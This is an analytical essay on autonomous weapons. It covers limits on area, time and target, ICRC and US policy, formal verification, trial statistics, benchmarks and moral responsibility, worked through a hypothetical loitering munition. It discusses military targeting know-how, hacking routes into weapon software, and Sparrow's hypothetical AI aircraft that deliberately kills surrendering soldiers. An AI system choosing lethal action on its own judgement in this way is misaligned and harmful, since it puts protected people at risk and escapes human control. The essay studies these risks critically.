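Training works best where people can label examples reliably but can't explain how they do it, as when they tell a tank from a truck. Written constraints are better for limits that should hold in every situation. Most designers will therefore want both, and some evidence suggests that combining them helps.

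Li and colleagues had five models judge 27 plans, first with only their own legal judgement and then with the lawyers' checklists. Agreement with human experts rose from 71.1 to 88.9 per cent, and the share of lawful plans that the models wrongly condemned fell from 20.0 to 6.2 per cent. With 27 cases, that improvement is only about five more correct verdicts per model. It also depended on lawyers having already done much of the interpreting, for example by breaking proportionality down into specific things to check. Having models reason in writing before they chose takes less effort but had a smaller effect, raising compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average.

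A hybrid also has to limit how much the trained part may decide. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) simulates drones that defend an area against intruders while birds and civilian drones fly through. A language model with low authority can only lower an object's priority, so the rest of the software may still send a defender after it, while a model with high authority can remove the object from the list. GPT-6.1 Sol, a strong model, used high authority well. As commander, it sent a defender after a bird or civilian drone in only 2 of the 361 rounds in which it saw one. High authority made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, perform worse. Designers therefore need to know how good their model is before they set the limits, because tight limits protect against a poor model's decisions but also prevent a good model from using its judgement.

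Written constraints can also depend on the judgement they are supposed to limit. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), a language model reads the rules of engagement and gives each pursuing robot a role, such as "defend", "capture" or "neutralize". Ordinary code then steers the robot, and a safety filter, which works much like a shield, restricts its movements. The code for capturing a target differs from the code for neutralising it only in the filter. The filter is exact, but the model's one-word answer determines which version applies. If a munition worked this way and its model classified the crew with raised arms as "fighting", the constraint that protects people who surrender would not apply.

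## Can limits on place, time and target make up for an incomplete specification?

A commander who doubts that a munition can recognise a mud-covered ambulance can restrict it to an area where ambulances are unlikely to be. The munition can easily stay within that area, but the commander has to make the difficult judgement, before launch, about whether an ambulance is likely to be there.

Burri (2017), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, uses this division of work to answer the anti-codifiability thesis. In the passage that Arandjelović quotes, Burri writes that such weapons "don't have to be morally sophisticated deliberators". They also don't have to replace soldiers in every circumstance or plan whole missions. It is enough if a conscientious officer deploys them only where the weapons can identify sufficient conditions for killing permissibly. Burri claims only that they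 would "almost exclusively" inflict permissible harm, which allows for some mistakes.

The argument depends on the word "sufficient". A full code would have to cover every permissible attack everywhere. The officer needs only one feature F that the weapon can detect and that settles the matter in one place for one period:

for every object x in the area during the mission: if x has F, then attacking x is permissible

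The smaller the area and the shorter the mission, the fewer objects could make this statement false. The sound of an enemy submarine may be sufficient in a stretch of open ocean, but the shape of an armoured vehicle is not in a town, where children may be standing next to it. Burri can therefore accept that applying a moral principle always takes interpretation, because the officer does it.

Arandjelović agrees that this shows some uses to be permissible, but finds it "unnecessarily limiting". Arandjelović holds that morality resists codification only because people judge inconsistently. If so, there is no special reason to confine machines to places where a human has already settled the moral questions. But limits can also prevent mistakes that involve no moral disagreement. Everyone would agree that the munition was wrong to classify an excavator as an armoured vehicle, which it did with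 a certainty of 0.97, and a commander could have prevented this by keeping the munition away from building sites.

A more serious worry is that few places are suitable. The ICRC's (2021) position on autonomous weapons gives as examples the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, a fenced military compound and an air exclusion zone. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons mostly in places like these. The ICRC expects future weapons to cover wider areas for longer, including towns, unless states agree on limits. Burri's argument therefore defends existing uses better than it defends the uses that critics fear. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* also objects that human input before an attack cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use.

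### How much a smaller area helps

Limits reduce what designers have to specify by preventing many situations. Suppose that 30 of the 40 yes-or-no features that produced about 1.1 trillion situations concern things like hospitals, buses and crowds. In a desert where all 30 are absent, only 10 features can vary, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 situations. Someone who settled one every second would finish in about 17 minutes. But nobody has settled the other situations, so the munition is no better prepared if a bus does appear.

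A commander can estimate how likely that is. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.02 civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, and that the munition searches 25 square kilometres for two hours. The expected number of encounters is

0.02 × 25 × 2 = 1

If vehicles arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of meeting none is e^−1, or about 37 per cent. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

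| Area searched | Time | Expected encounters | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km² | 2 hours | 1 | 37% |
| 25 km² | 30 minutes | 0.25 | 78% |
| 5 km² | 2 hours | 0.2 | 82% |
| 5 km² | 30 minutes | 0.05 | 95% |

An encounter does harm only if the munition attacks. If it wrongly attacks 1 in 100 of the civilian vehicles it meets, the largest mission causes 0.01 wrongful strikes on average. A munition that wrongly attacks 1 in 5 would cause the same number on the smallest mission, where it meets an average of 0.05 civilian vehicles (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). So tight limits can make up for bad recognition, at least on a single mission.

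However, the smaller area also contains fewer targets. If armoured vehicles are spread as evenly as civilian ones, the commander has to fly twenty small missions to find as many targets as on one large mission. Together, the twenty missions have one expected encounter and a 37 per cent chance of none, the same as the large mission. With the worse munition, they would cause twenty times as many wrongful strikes as the large mission would with the better one. Tight limits therefore help most when the commander uses them to choose places with more military traffic and less civilian traffic than average, or has someone recheck each area before each launch.

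### When vehicles don't arrive independently

The calculation assumes that vehicles arrive independently, but families who flee a town often travel together. If the same number of vehicles came in groups of ten, the munition would meet an average of 0.1 groups on the large mission and would have a 90 per cent chance of meeting none. But if it did meet a group, it would meet ten vehicles at once. A commander could fly several quiet missions and conclude that the area was safe, although the average was still one vehicle per mission.

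Roads cause a different error. If all the traffic in the 25 square kilometres uses one road, shrinking the area around that road doesn't remove any vehicles. Only the shorter time reduces encounters, so the half-hour mission has 0.25 expected encounters instead of 0.05, and the chance of none is 78 per cent instead of 95. Armoured vehicles use roads too, so a commander will want the road inside the area.

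The attack can also change the rate. A first strike may bring an ambulance or lead people in a nearby village to leave. The estimate that justified the first strike is then too low for the second, which is a good reason to limit the number of strikes as well as the area and time.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC recommended in May 2021 that states adopt binding rules with two prohibitions. One covers weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other covers weapons that someone designs or uses to target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended a combination of limits:

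- on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature
- on duration, area and scale of use
- on situations, for example only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- on how people and the machine interact, so that someone can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

A later ICRC position paper explains that targets should be limited because the commander's judgement about what counts as a military objective must still be correct when the weapon strikes. Tanks, warships and military radars rarely change their status. A civilian truck that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only during that use, and a weapon that targets such trucks might hit a family fleeing in the same model. Restricting a weapon to objects whose status rarely changes therefore serves some of the same purpose as a limit on time.

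The paper also discusses a case very close to the calculation above, in which a commander activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers and could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The ICRC considers such an attack indiscriminate and so unlawful, but gives no figure for how likely a strike on a civilian vehicle has to be. The largest mission, with one expected encounter and an error rate of 1 in 100, has about a 1 per cent chance of a wrongful strike. Lawyers might disagree about whether that is acceptable, and limits on place, time and target don't resolve the disagreement.

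These limits also do little to protect soldiers who surrender. An area without civilians can still contain an armoured vehicle whose crew has climbed out with raised arms, and the munition may attack the vehicle and kill them. The vehicle is military by nature, so the ICRC's limit on targets allows the attack, and the crew are not civilians, so the limit on situations doesn't protect them either. Supervision might save them if someone is watching and has time to intervene. Otherwise, only a restriction to unmanned targets, such as incoming missiles, would reliably prevent such deaths.

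States have relied on similar limits for more than a century. A 1907 convention on naval mines required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions still allows some weapons with submunitions if they carry fewer than ten and each submunition detects and engages a single object and can deactivate itself.

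States have already tried limits on place and time for a weapon that its victims trigger, the landmine, and most found them inadequate. In 1996, states required fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines could function, but in 1997 most agreed to ban anti-personnel mines completely. The ICRC uses this precedent to support its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The comparison is imperfect, because a mine may lie forgotten in the ground for decades, whereas a loitering munition runs out of fuel.

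### The American directive and the Geneva talks

The US Department of Defense regulates autonomy in its weapons through Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a weapon completes its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operators' intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request operator input. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised systems from this review, such as those that defend a base against incoming missiles.

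Like the ICRC, the directive relies on limits, but it lets the user set them. It rules out no class of target, and an officer who intends a weapon to search a whole province for a day satisfies the requirement for a limit, although the attack must still comply with the law of war. Any such policy also applies only to weapons that fit its definitions. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update, because the Pentagon's push to integrate AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

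The expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the scale of a weapon's operation "when necessary". This list closely resembles the ICRC's, but "when necessary" allows each state to decide that no limit is needed.

| | ICRC position | US directive (2023) | Expert group's conclusions (2023) |
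|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Objects that are military by nature, never people | No class ruled out | Limits "when necessary" |
| Area and duration | Strict limits, without figures | Whatever matches the intentions of commander and operators | Limits "when necessary" |
| Presence of civilians | Ruled out | Subject to the law of war | Subject to the law of war |
| Human role | Supervision and the ability to intervene | "Appropriate" human judgement | Training and instructions for operators |
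| Status | Proposal for a treaty | Binding within the US military | Not binding |

All three leave a commander to estimate how many civilians will enter an area and decide how much risk is acceptable. The ICRC would narrow that judgement most, because its rule against using weapons where civilians are present would exclude most towns without any calculation.

### Why the states did not agree

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal for treaty negotiations was weakened during the week of the Convention's review conference in November 2026. At first, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Friday afternoon, the text proposed a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that meant. At about two on Saturday morning, it proposed to negotiate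 an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty, but the changes in wording themselves show the proposal weakening. The experts who will draft the instrument have no instruction to include any limits on place, time or target.

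JURIST reports that a bloc of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters of a binding protocol. Most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes, according to JURIST, states that are only open to negotiating one. The Convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a mandate even if a large majority supports it.

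The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

Russia's legal argument is stronger than it may seem, because the ICRC also derives most of its limits from existing law. It thinks a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of them. But the ICRC also says that states disagree about what existing law requires, and a rule that each state interprets for itself gives that state's enemies little assurance. A treaty could settle some of these disagreements, though it would be less useful if it only repeated "when necessary".

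### Regulating by risk

Fixed limits apply equally to similar missions even when the danger differs. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose that regulators assess the overall risk first. They adapt a framework that divides risk into four parts, taken from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.

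For the loitering munition, the hazard includes its explosive charge, range, flight time and tendency to misidentify vehicles. The exposure is everyone and everything within its reach, including bridges and power plants. The vulnerability is whatever makes them easier to harm, as when disabled residents can't leave the area. The response is what people do to reduce the danger, such as geofencing (software that keeps the munition inside a marked area), a time limit or remote deactivation.

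Limits on place, time and target interact, so the same half-hour limit may be acceptable over a desert but reckless over a market. Regulators would combine the likelihood and severity of harm, account for the quality of the evidence, and compare the result with the risk a community is willing to accept. When calculating the chance of an encounter, a figure of 95 per cent based on last month's traffic is much less reliable than the same figure based on this morning's.

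Blanchard and colleagues also see a problem with the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons. Predictability is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how predictable a weapon must be. They also would not consider predictability in isolation, since a very unpredictable weapon that can do almost no damage might be acceptable.

This flexibility makes the limits harder to apply consistently. An officer can check whether a weapon has been flying for more than thirty minutes, but two officers may disagree in good faith about whether its risk is moderate. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of many interested groups to settle how much risk is tolerable, but admit that it is hard to say which global community the forum would represent. The people who live in the search area have the strongest claim to a say, but they are the least likely to get one during a war.

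### What can change after launch

Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely controlled drone. The same jamming prevents anyone from supervising an autonomous weapon. Where supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC would require a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a backup that deactivates it. Since 2012, the American directive has barred certain semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects, from choosing new targets when they lose contact. This rule does little to restrict a munition that was choosing its own targets from the start.

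Designers could make the munition abort as soon as it loses its link, but then any enemy with a jammer could defeat it, and commanders would want to turn the feature off. A timer is harder to defeat because it needs no signal. A geofence is easier to defeat than a timer because an enemy who fakes the satellite signal can make the munition calculate that it is still inside its area when it has drifted over a village. Designers can reduce this danger by having the munition compare the satellite position with one calculated from its own record of speed and heading, and abort if the two don't match.

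Front lines also move. Suppose the 25 square kilometres form a square with five-kilometre sides and the front advances across it at one kilometre per hour. After two hours, the attacker's own troops hold 10 square kilometres, or 40 per cent of the area. Medical vehicles may follow them, and enemy soldiers there may be surrendering. If the square covered only 5 square kilometres, the troops would hold about 22 per cent of it after half an hour at the same speed. The smaller limits help, but someone would still have to redraw the area during the mission, which requires a working link.

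Commanders can misjudge a time limit by counting from the start of the search instead of from the last observation of the area. If a drone last photographed the smaller area ninety minutes before the munition began its half-hour search, vehicles have had two hours to enter by the end of the search, not thirty minutes. If those that enter stay there, the expected number of encounters is 0.02 × 5 × 2 = 0.2, and the chance of none falls from 95 to 82 per cent. The ICRC holds that attackers must keep their information up to date until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. A commander could therefore limit the time since someone last observed the area instead of the flight time, and the munition could enforce that limit with the same clock.

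## How could one show that a weapon keeps to its specification?

Engineers can easily test a thirty-minute time limit by starting the munition's clock and checking whether the munition breaks off when the time runs out. It is much harder to show that the munition will never strike while a red cross is in view, because the cross could appear at any point in the flight, together with any number of other things.

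Even if the engineers managed this, they would only have completed verification, which shows that the munition satisfies its specification. They would still need validation, which establishes that the specification is right. A munition could pass verification and still destroy an ambulance if its specification left out ambulances.

### Checking every path

A model checker is a program that works through every possible run of another program, or of a simplified model of it, and compares each run with a property written in logic. Suppose the munition's decision system has three modes:

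- Search: if it registers an armoured vehicle, it starts tracking.
- Track: if it registers a red cross or a surrender, or loses the vehicle, it goes back to searching. Otherwise it dives.
- Dive: it strikes.

At each step, the sensors report three yes-or-no facts: whether they detect an armoured vehicle, a red cross and a surrender. That makes eight combinations, so with three modes there are 24 cases. The designers want to prove

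□(strike → ¬cross)

which means that at all times, if the munition strikes, it is not registering a red cross.

The checker finds a run that breaks this property. The munition registers a vehicle, detects no cross while tracking it, and dives. The cross then comes into view, but the munition strikes anyway. Several hundred test flights could have missed this if the cross was always visible from the start. After the designers add the missing check to the dive mode, the checker goes through the 24 cases again and finds no violation, which proves that this small program satisfies the property.

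Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases to check, so formal verification works best on a small component that reasons with explicit rules, such as Arkin's governor. Dennis and Fisher (2024) write in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that formally verifying systems that learn their ethics purely from data may be beyond current methods. In that case, such systems can only be checked by ordinary testing.

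### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is about what the software registers. If mud hides an ambulance's red cross, the munition registers no cross and strikes the ambulance without violating the proven property.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) accept this restriction deliberately. They prove □B¬bad, that the software always believes nothing bad is happening, where its beliefs (B) are the statements it has stored about its situation. They don't try to prove □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, because, they argue, nobody can model the real world completely, and trying to would hide the proof's assumptions deep inside the model. Instead, they give the software every possible combination of inputs and check what it chooses.

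Their example is a robot that searches nine squares of rubble for a buried person. They proved that if the robot never registers a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To prove that it will find the person, they had to add three assumptions: its sensors register a person exactly when one is in the same square, its motors take it where it believes it is going, and the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched. The munition would need similar assumptions about crosses and surrenders, and only tests of its perception could support them.

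The law makes this gap more serious. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that the law protects combatants who "should be recognized" as hors de combat, whatever the attacker believes. So proving that the munition never attacks anyone it registers as surrendering doesn't show that it obeys the law.

A correct decision procedure can also produce bad results with perfect information. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) put a robot on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. Two simulated humans moved towards the hole at random, and the robot could save them by getting in their way. Before each move, a "consequence engine" predicted the outcome of every available action and kept only the actions that were best for the humans. A model checker gave the engine four actions with every possible combination of four bad outcomes,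 or 65,536 combinations if each outcome can be present or absent for each action. It proved that the engine selects an action that lets a human fall only if every other action would also let one fall.

On the grid, however, one of the humans fell into the hole about 72 per cent of the time, even though the engine satisfied its specification throughout. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, which left the hole between it and that human. The engine looked only one action ahead, so it couldn't account for the move leaving the robot without a good option later.

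Dennis, Fisher and others have also verified software for an uncrewed aircraft. They proved that it selects a plan that violates an ethical principle only if all the other available plans are worse, as Dennis and Fisher describe in their earlier survey. The plans reached the software already labelled with the principles they would violate, so the proof doesn't cover the labelling. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that this kind of check assumes a single context that the designers have foreseen. The objection is partly right, because the checker covers only facts that somebody put into the model, though it does cover combinations of those facts that nobody thought of.

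If engineers can't prove compliance beforehand, they can check each action as it happens. Kekatos (2026) proposes this for language models that help military staff in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. Separate monitors check different aspects of a written rule, and the software combines their verdicts into one decision that people can audit. Like the governor, a monitor on a munition would still depend on its sensors.

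### The house that would not evacuate

Designers can't validate a specification just by showing it to the people it affects and asking them to approve it. Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper gives a good example of why. They had programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic moral theology. It permits an action with bad side effects only if the bad effects are neither intended nor the means to the good ones, and the good outweighs the bad.

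In the example, a fire breaks out at night. Getting the occupants to safety has a value of +10, and having the lights on has a value of −1 because it uses electricity. The occupants can't find their way out in the dark, so the house should turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave. It did not evacuate them, because the principle forbids using anything bad as a means to something good. The lights counted as bad because of their negative value, and people needed them to escape.

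Each line of this specification looks sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to fix it, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later effect of the lights rather than part of the means of escape. A munition could fail in the same way if its designers rated burning fuel as slightly bad and it had to burn fuel to climb away from an ambulance.

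Dennis and Fisher say engineers should check two kinds of property. The first check is whether the software implements its ethical theory correctly, for example by always choosing the least unethical option according to that theory. The smart home passed this check, since the principle does forbid the evacuation. The second check, which exposes the mistake, is whether the software does the right thing in particular scenarios, for example by always evacuating in a fire, whatever the time of day.

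In a further scenario, an aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its rules rank harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. It may have up to four places to land: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The model checker went through every combination of available places and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable.

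Scenario checks work when people agree on the right answer and somebody has thought of the scenario. Most people would agree that a munition must not strike a recognised ambulance. But the experts surveyed by Statman and colleagues did not agree on how many civilian deaths an attack on a headquarters justifies, so there is no agreed answer to check a machine against. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" that compares a machine's choice with an ethicist's. This test has the same problem, because a machine could match one of the surveyed experts and be far from another.

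### Thirty thousand clean trials

Proofs can't establish how often the munition mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, so engineers have to estimate this from trials. Suppose it fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

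(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take almost three years at thirty a day. If the test allows one failure, they need about 47,000 trials.

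The standard is also harder to meet than it sounds. A munition with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. It would need a rate of about 1 in 43,000 to have an even chance.

The content of the trials matters as much as their number. If only 300 of the 30,000 include a red cross, the bound for encounters with red crosses is 1 per cent. If engineers simulate 100 scenes 300 times each with slightly different lighting, and the munition reacts to each scene in much the same way every time, the result is closer to 100 independent trials than 30,000, and the bound is about 3 per cent.

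In war, one also cannot assume that future encounters will resemble the trials. Weather, uniforms and traffic change, and a trained classifier may fail under conditions that its examples did not include. Worse, an enemy will search for failures. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 random encounters may happen every time if the enemy works out what triggers it. Software updates are a problem too, because the earlier trials tested a different program. Nallur notes that a small change to the code, even a typo, could have completely reversed the priorities of one robot programmed with Asimov's laws.

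Testing is still useful, since a munition that fails 20 times in its first 300 trials is plainly unfit. But trials are much better at exposing a bad weapon than at proving that a weapon will make almost no mistakes.

### Reliable for what, and in whose hands?

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that people should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task when a particular user operates it. Wood thinks it is a mistake to look for a single failure rate. Even a rifle doesn't have one, because it jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest. The rate also depends on the user, since a trained marine regularly clears out the sand.

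A weapon can also behave reliably and still do the wrong thing, as with a Harpy that hits a radar on top of a school. Wood gives a similar example of an anti-radiation missile that homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view. If it hits a civilian transmitter, Wood attributes this to the user's negligence, not to any unreliability in the missile.

This is a convincing objection to a single score, but meeting it would take even more testing. Suppose commanders want a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in desert, forest and town, by day and by night. Testing the six settings separately would take 180,000 trials without a failure. Armed forces could avoid most of this testing by limiting the munition to the settings they have tested.

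The comparison with the marine is also weaker once the munition is in the air. Marines can keep clearing sand from their rifles during a fight, but users may be unable to help a munition that has lost its radio link. The users' skill lies mostly in preparing it and choosing where to send it, so they need separate test results for each setting, including those where it did badly.

### Scoring ethical difficulty

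DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to produce results of this kind. Its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. The contracts are for simulations that generate many increasingly difficult versions of a scenario, not for weapons. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller describes ASIMOV as a two-phase, 24-month programme. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

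The most detailed published results come from *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by a team that includes Kitware and the simulation company Duality. Duality AI (2025) says it is working with Kitware on ASIMOV. *REBAR* starts from five principles for military AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It breaks these down in stages into 135 things that a simulation can measure, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle.

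Each measurement has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on factors such as fog, rain and altitude. The score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the checks the system passed, and the confidence is the share of checks it passed.

| | Difficulty 30 | Difficulty 80 | Difficulty 50 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
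| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

The second run gets a higher score because the system failed the easiest check. Diller and colleagues chose this method to keep successes and failures separate, so anyone who reads both columns will see the failure. But a buyer who compares only the scores would prefer the worse run.

Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter in 215 configurations, having it search for targets such as a mobile radar. It recognised military and civilian objects well and usually completed its mission. It was also supposed to avoid marking targets near civilians, but it often marked them anyway, even in easy configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be present. Better cameras wouldn't solve the problem, because the drone had recognised the bystanders but didn't take them into account in its decisions.

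The difficulty scale is less convincing. A configuration is only as difficult as its easiest factor, so a flight through thick fog counts as easy if there is no rain. This avoids overstating a success, but a failure in an "easy" configuration may have happened in bad conditions. Many of the factors also measure how hard it is to see rather than how hard it is to decide. The armoured vehicle's crew with their arms raised would be a difficult case even at noon under a clear sky.

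Diller and colleagues acknowledge that breaking principles down into measurements takes a great deal of expert work, and that a simulation can't test whether a physical kill switch works. Someone also has to think of each measurement, and *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) raises this objection to benchmarks in general: "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure".

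Combining the measurements raises the problem of weights again. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose that software calculate the weights during simulated tests, when there are too many scenarios for people to judge. They assume that good measures of ethical qualities already exist. In their approach, a quality that varies little between scenarios should count for less. They apply this to casualties, which would get less weight if they were high in every scenario. That makes sense for telling options apart, since a quality that is the same everywhere doesn't favour any of them. But it would be a poor measure of moral importance, because deaths would count for less in a campaign that killed many people in every scenario. Akay and colleagues would have a commander approve the measures beforehand and make the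 final choice, which is some protection, but an autonomous weapon that chose its own targets with such weights would lack that protection.

### Does ethical software help hackers?

Tests and proofs apply only to the software that the engineers examined, so they give little assurance if an enemy can change it. Klincewicz argues that making a weapon ethical makes such tampering more likely, because the complex software it needs would have more bugs for hackers to exploit. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program reserves too little memory for incoming data, and an attacker hides commands in the part that spills over. Klincewicz concludes that two requirements in the 2012 US directive conflict, because a weapon sophisticated enough to avoid unintended attacks would be very hard to protect from tampering.

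The link between complexity and bugs is well established, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Klincewicz cites militants in Iraq who intercepted video from Predator drones. Those drones had no ethical software, so the example shows that military drones were already vulnerable, but not that ethical software would make them much more vulnerable. Klincewicz's conclusion also depends on the assumption, acknowledged in a note, that hacked weapons would do more harm than soldiers who break the rules. This may be true, because one flaw could give an enemy control of thousands of identical munitions.

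A smaller specification avoids part of the objection. Galliott and Scholz's MinAI needs only a short list of prohibitions, which engineers could put in a separate component small enough for model checking. If that component performs the final check before release, a hacker who takes over the targeting software still has to get past it. But the weapon also contains a neural network that recognises objects, a navigation system and perhaps a radio, and a shorter list of rules doesn't make any of these simpler. A hacker could make the recognition software miss a red cross without changing the rules. A hijacked weapon could also attack anything the list leaves out, such as a passenger train.

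Designers could instead cut off all communication after launch to keep hackers out. Klincewicz replies that the weapon would then be useful only in stable and predictable places, such as open desert or water, and may still need satellite signals to find its position. This restriction to predictable places matters little for a munition that searches a patch of open sea for half an hour, because tight operating limits would keep it in such places anyway. In a town, the software would have to be far more complex, and cutting the link would also prevent a commander from calling off an attack when a school bus arrives.

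## Who is responsible for decisions the specification left open?

Suppose the munition dives on the armoured vehicle, and the blast kills two medics in an army ambulance beside it. The ambulance was green, with a red cross in plain view, but the munition had classified it as an ordinary truck. Under full codification, investigators would look up the entry for this scene. If the entry was "attack", they could ask the people who wrote and approved it why they did so. If it was "hold fire", the machine must have misclassified the scene, and the code would be little help in finding out who was at fault.

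Suppose an autonomous munition kills medics, and its partial specification has no entry covering that case. The developers chose the training pictures, a weapons office set the confidence thresholds, and a commander drew the search area. The designers decided that the munition should attack unless it recognised something protected. The strike resulted from these choices together, but none of these people chose to kill the medics, and perhaps none expected it.

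### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that we could not fairly hold anyone responsible for what sufficiently autonomous weapons do. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers it has correctly identified as having laid down their weapons, possibly because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human had done this, we would try that person for a war crime, so Sparrow considers who could be held responsible for the aircraft's action.

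The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

A commander who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks the same is true of weapons that are only somewhat unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders don't determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander.

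The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a moral person at risk.

The argument also needs the premise that someone must be responsible for the deaths in a just war. Sparrow considers this the least respect we owe an enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Accidents for which no one is to blame happen in every war, but a weapon that typically causes them is unethical. An army could simply blame the commanding officer, but that would be unfair to the officer.

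Sparrow's aircraft has values of its own and can revise them. The munition has no values of its own and cannot revise its goals. Such weapons "inherit their goals from us", in the words of the essay on the APA's blog. Sparrow also accepts that existing weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go awry. The strike on the ambulance is therefore closer to a stray shell than to the murder of prisoners. But people who fix a procedure may not know what kind of mistake it will make, whereas a gunner knows roughly where stray shells land. Partial specification therefore raises a milder version of Sparrow's problem.

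### Recklessness and permissible failure

Burri, as quoted by Arandjelović, replies with the example of a programmer who hides the software's "crucial unpredictabilities". Burri calls this programmer reckless and morally responsible for any unforeseeable harm that results. Arandjelović objects that this changes the subject, because the argument was about harm nobody could foresee, but this programmer knew the software might misbehave.

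Arandjelović is right about that, but Burri's example also shows that people can be responsible for a strike even if they didn't foresee that particular strike. Someone who launches a weapon near ambulances, knowing that they can't predict how it will behave there, has no excuse. Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone involved tested the weapon, disclosed its limits and took care, but the medics still died.

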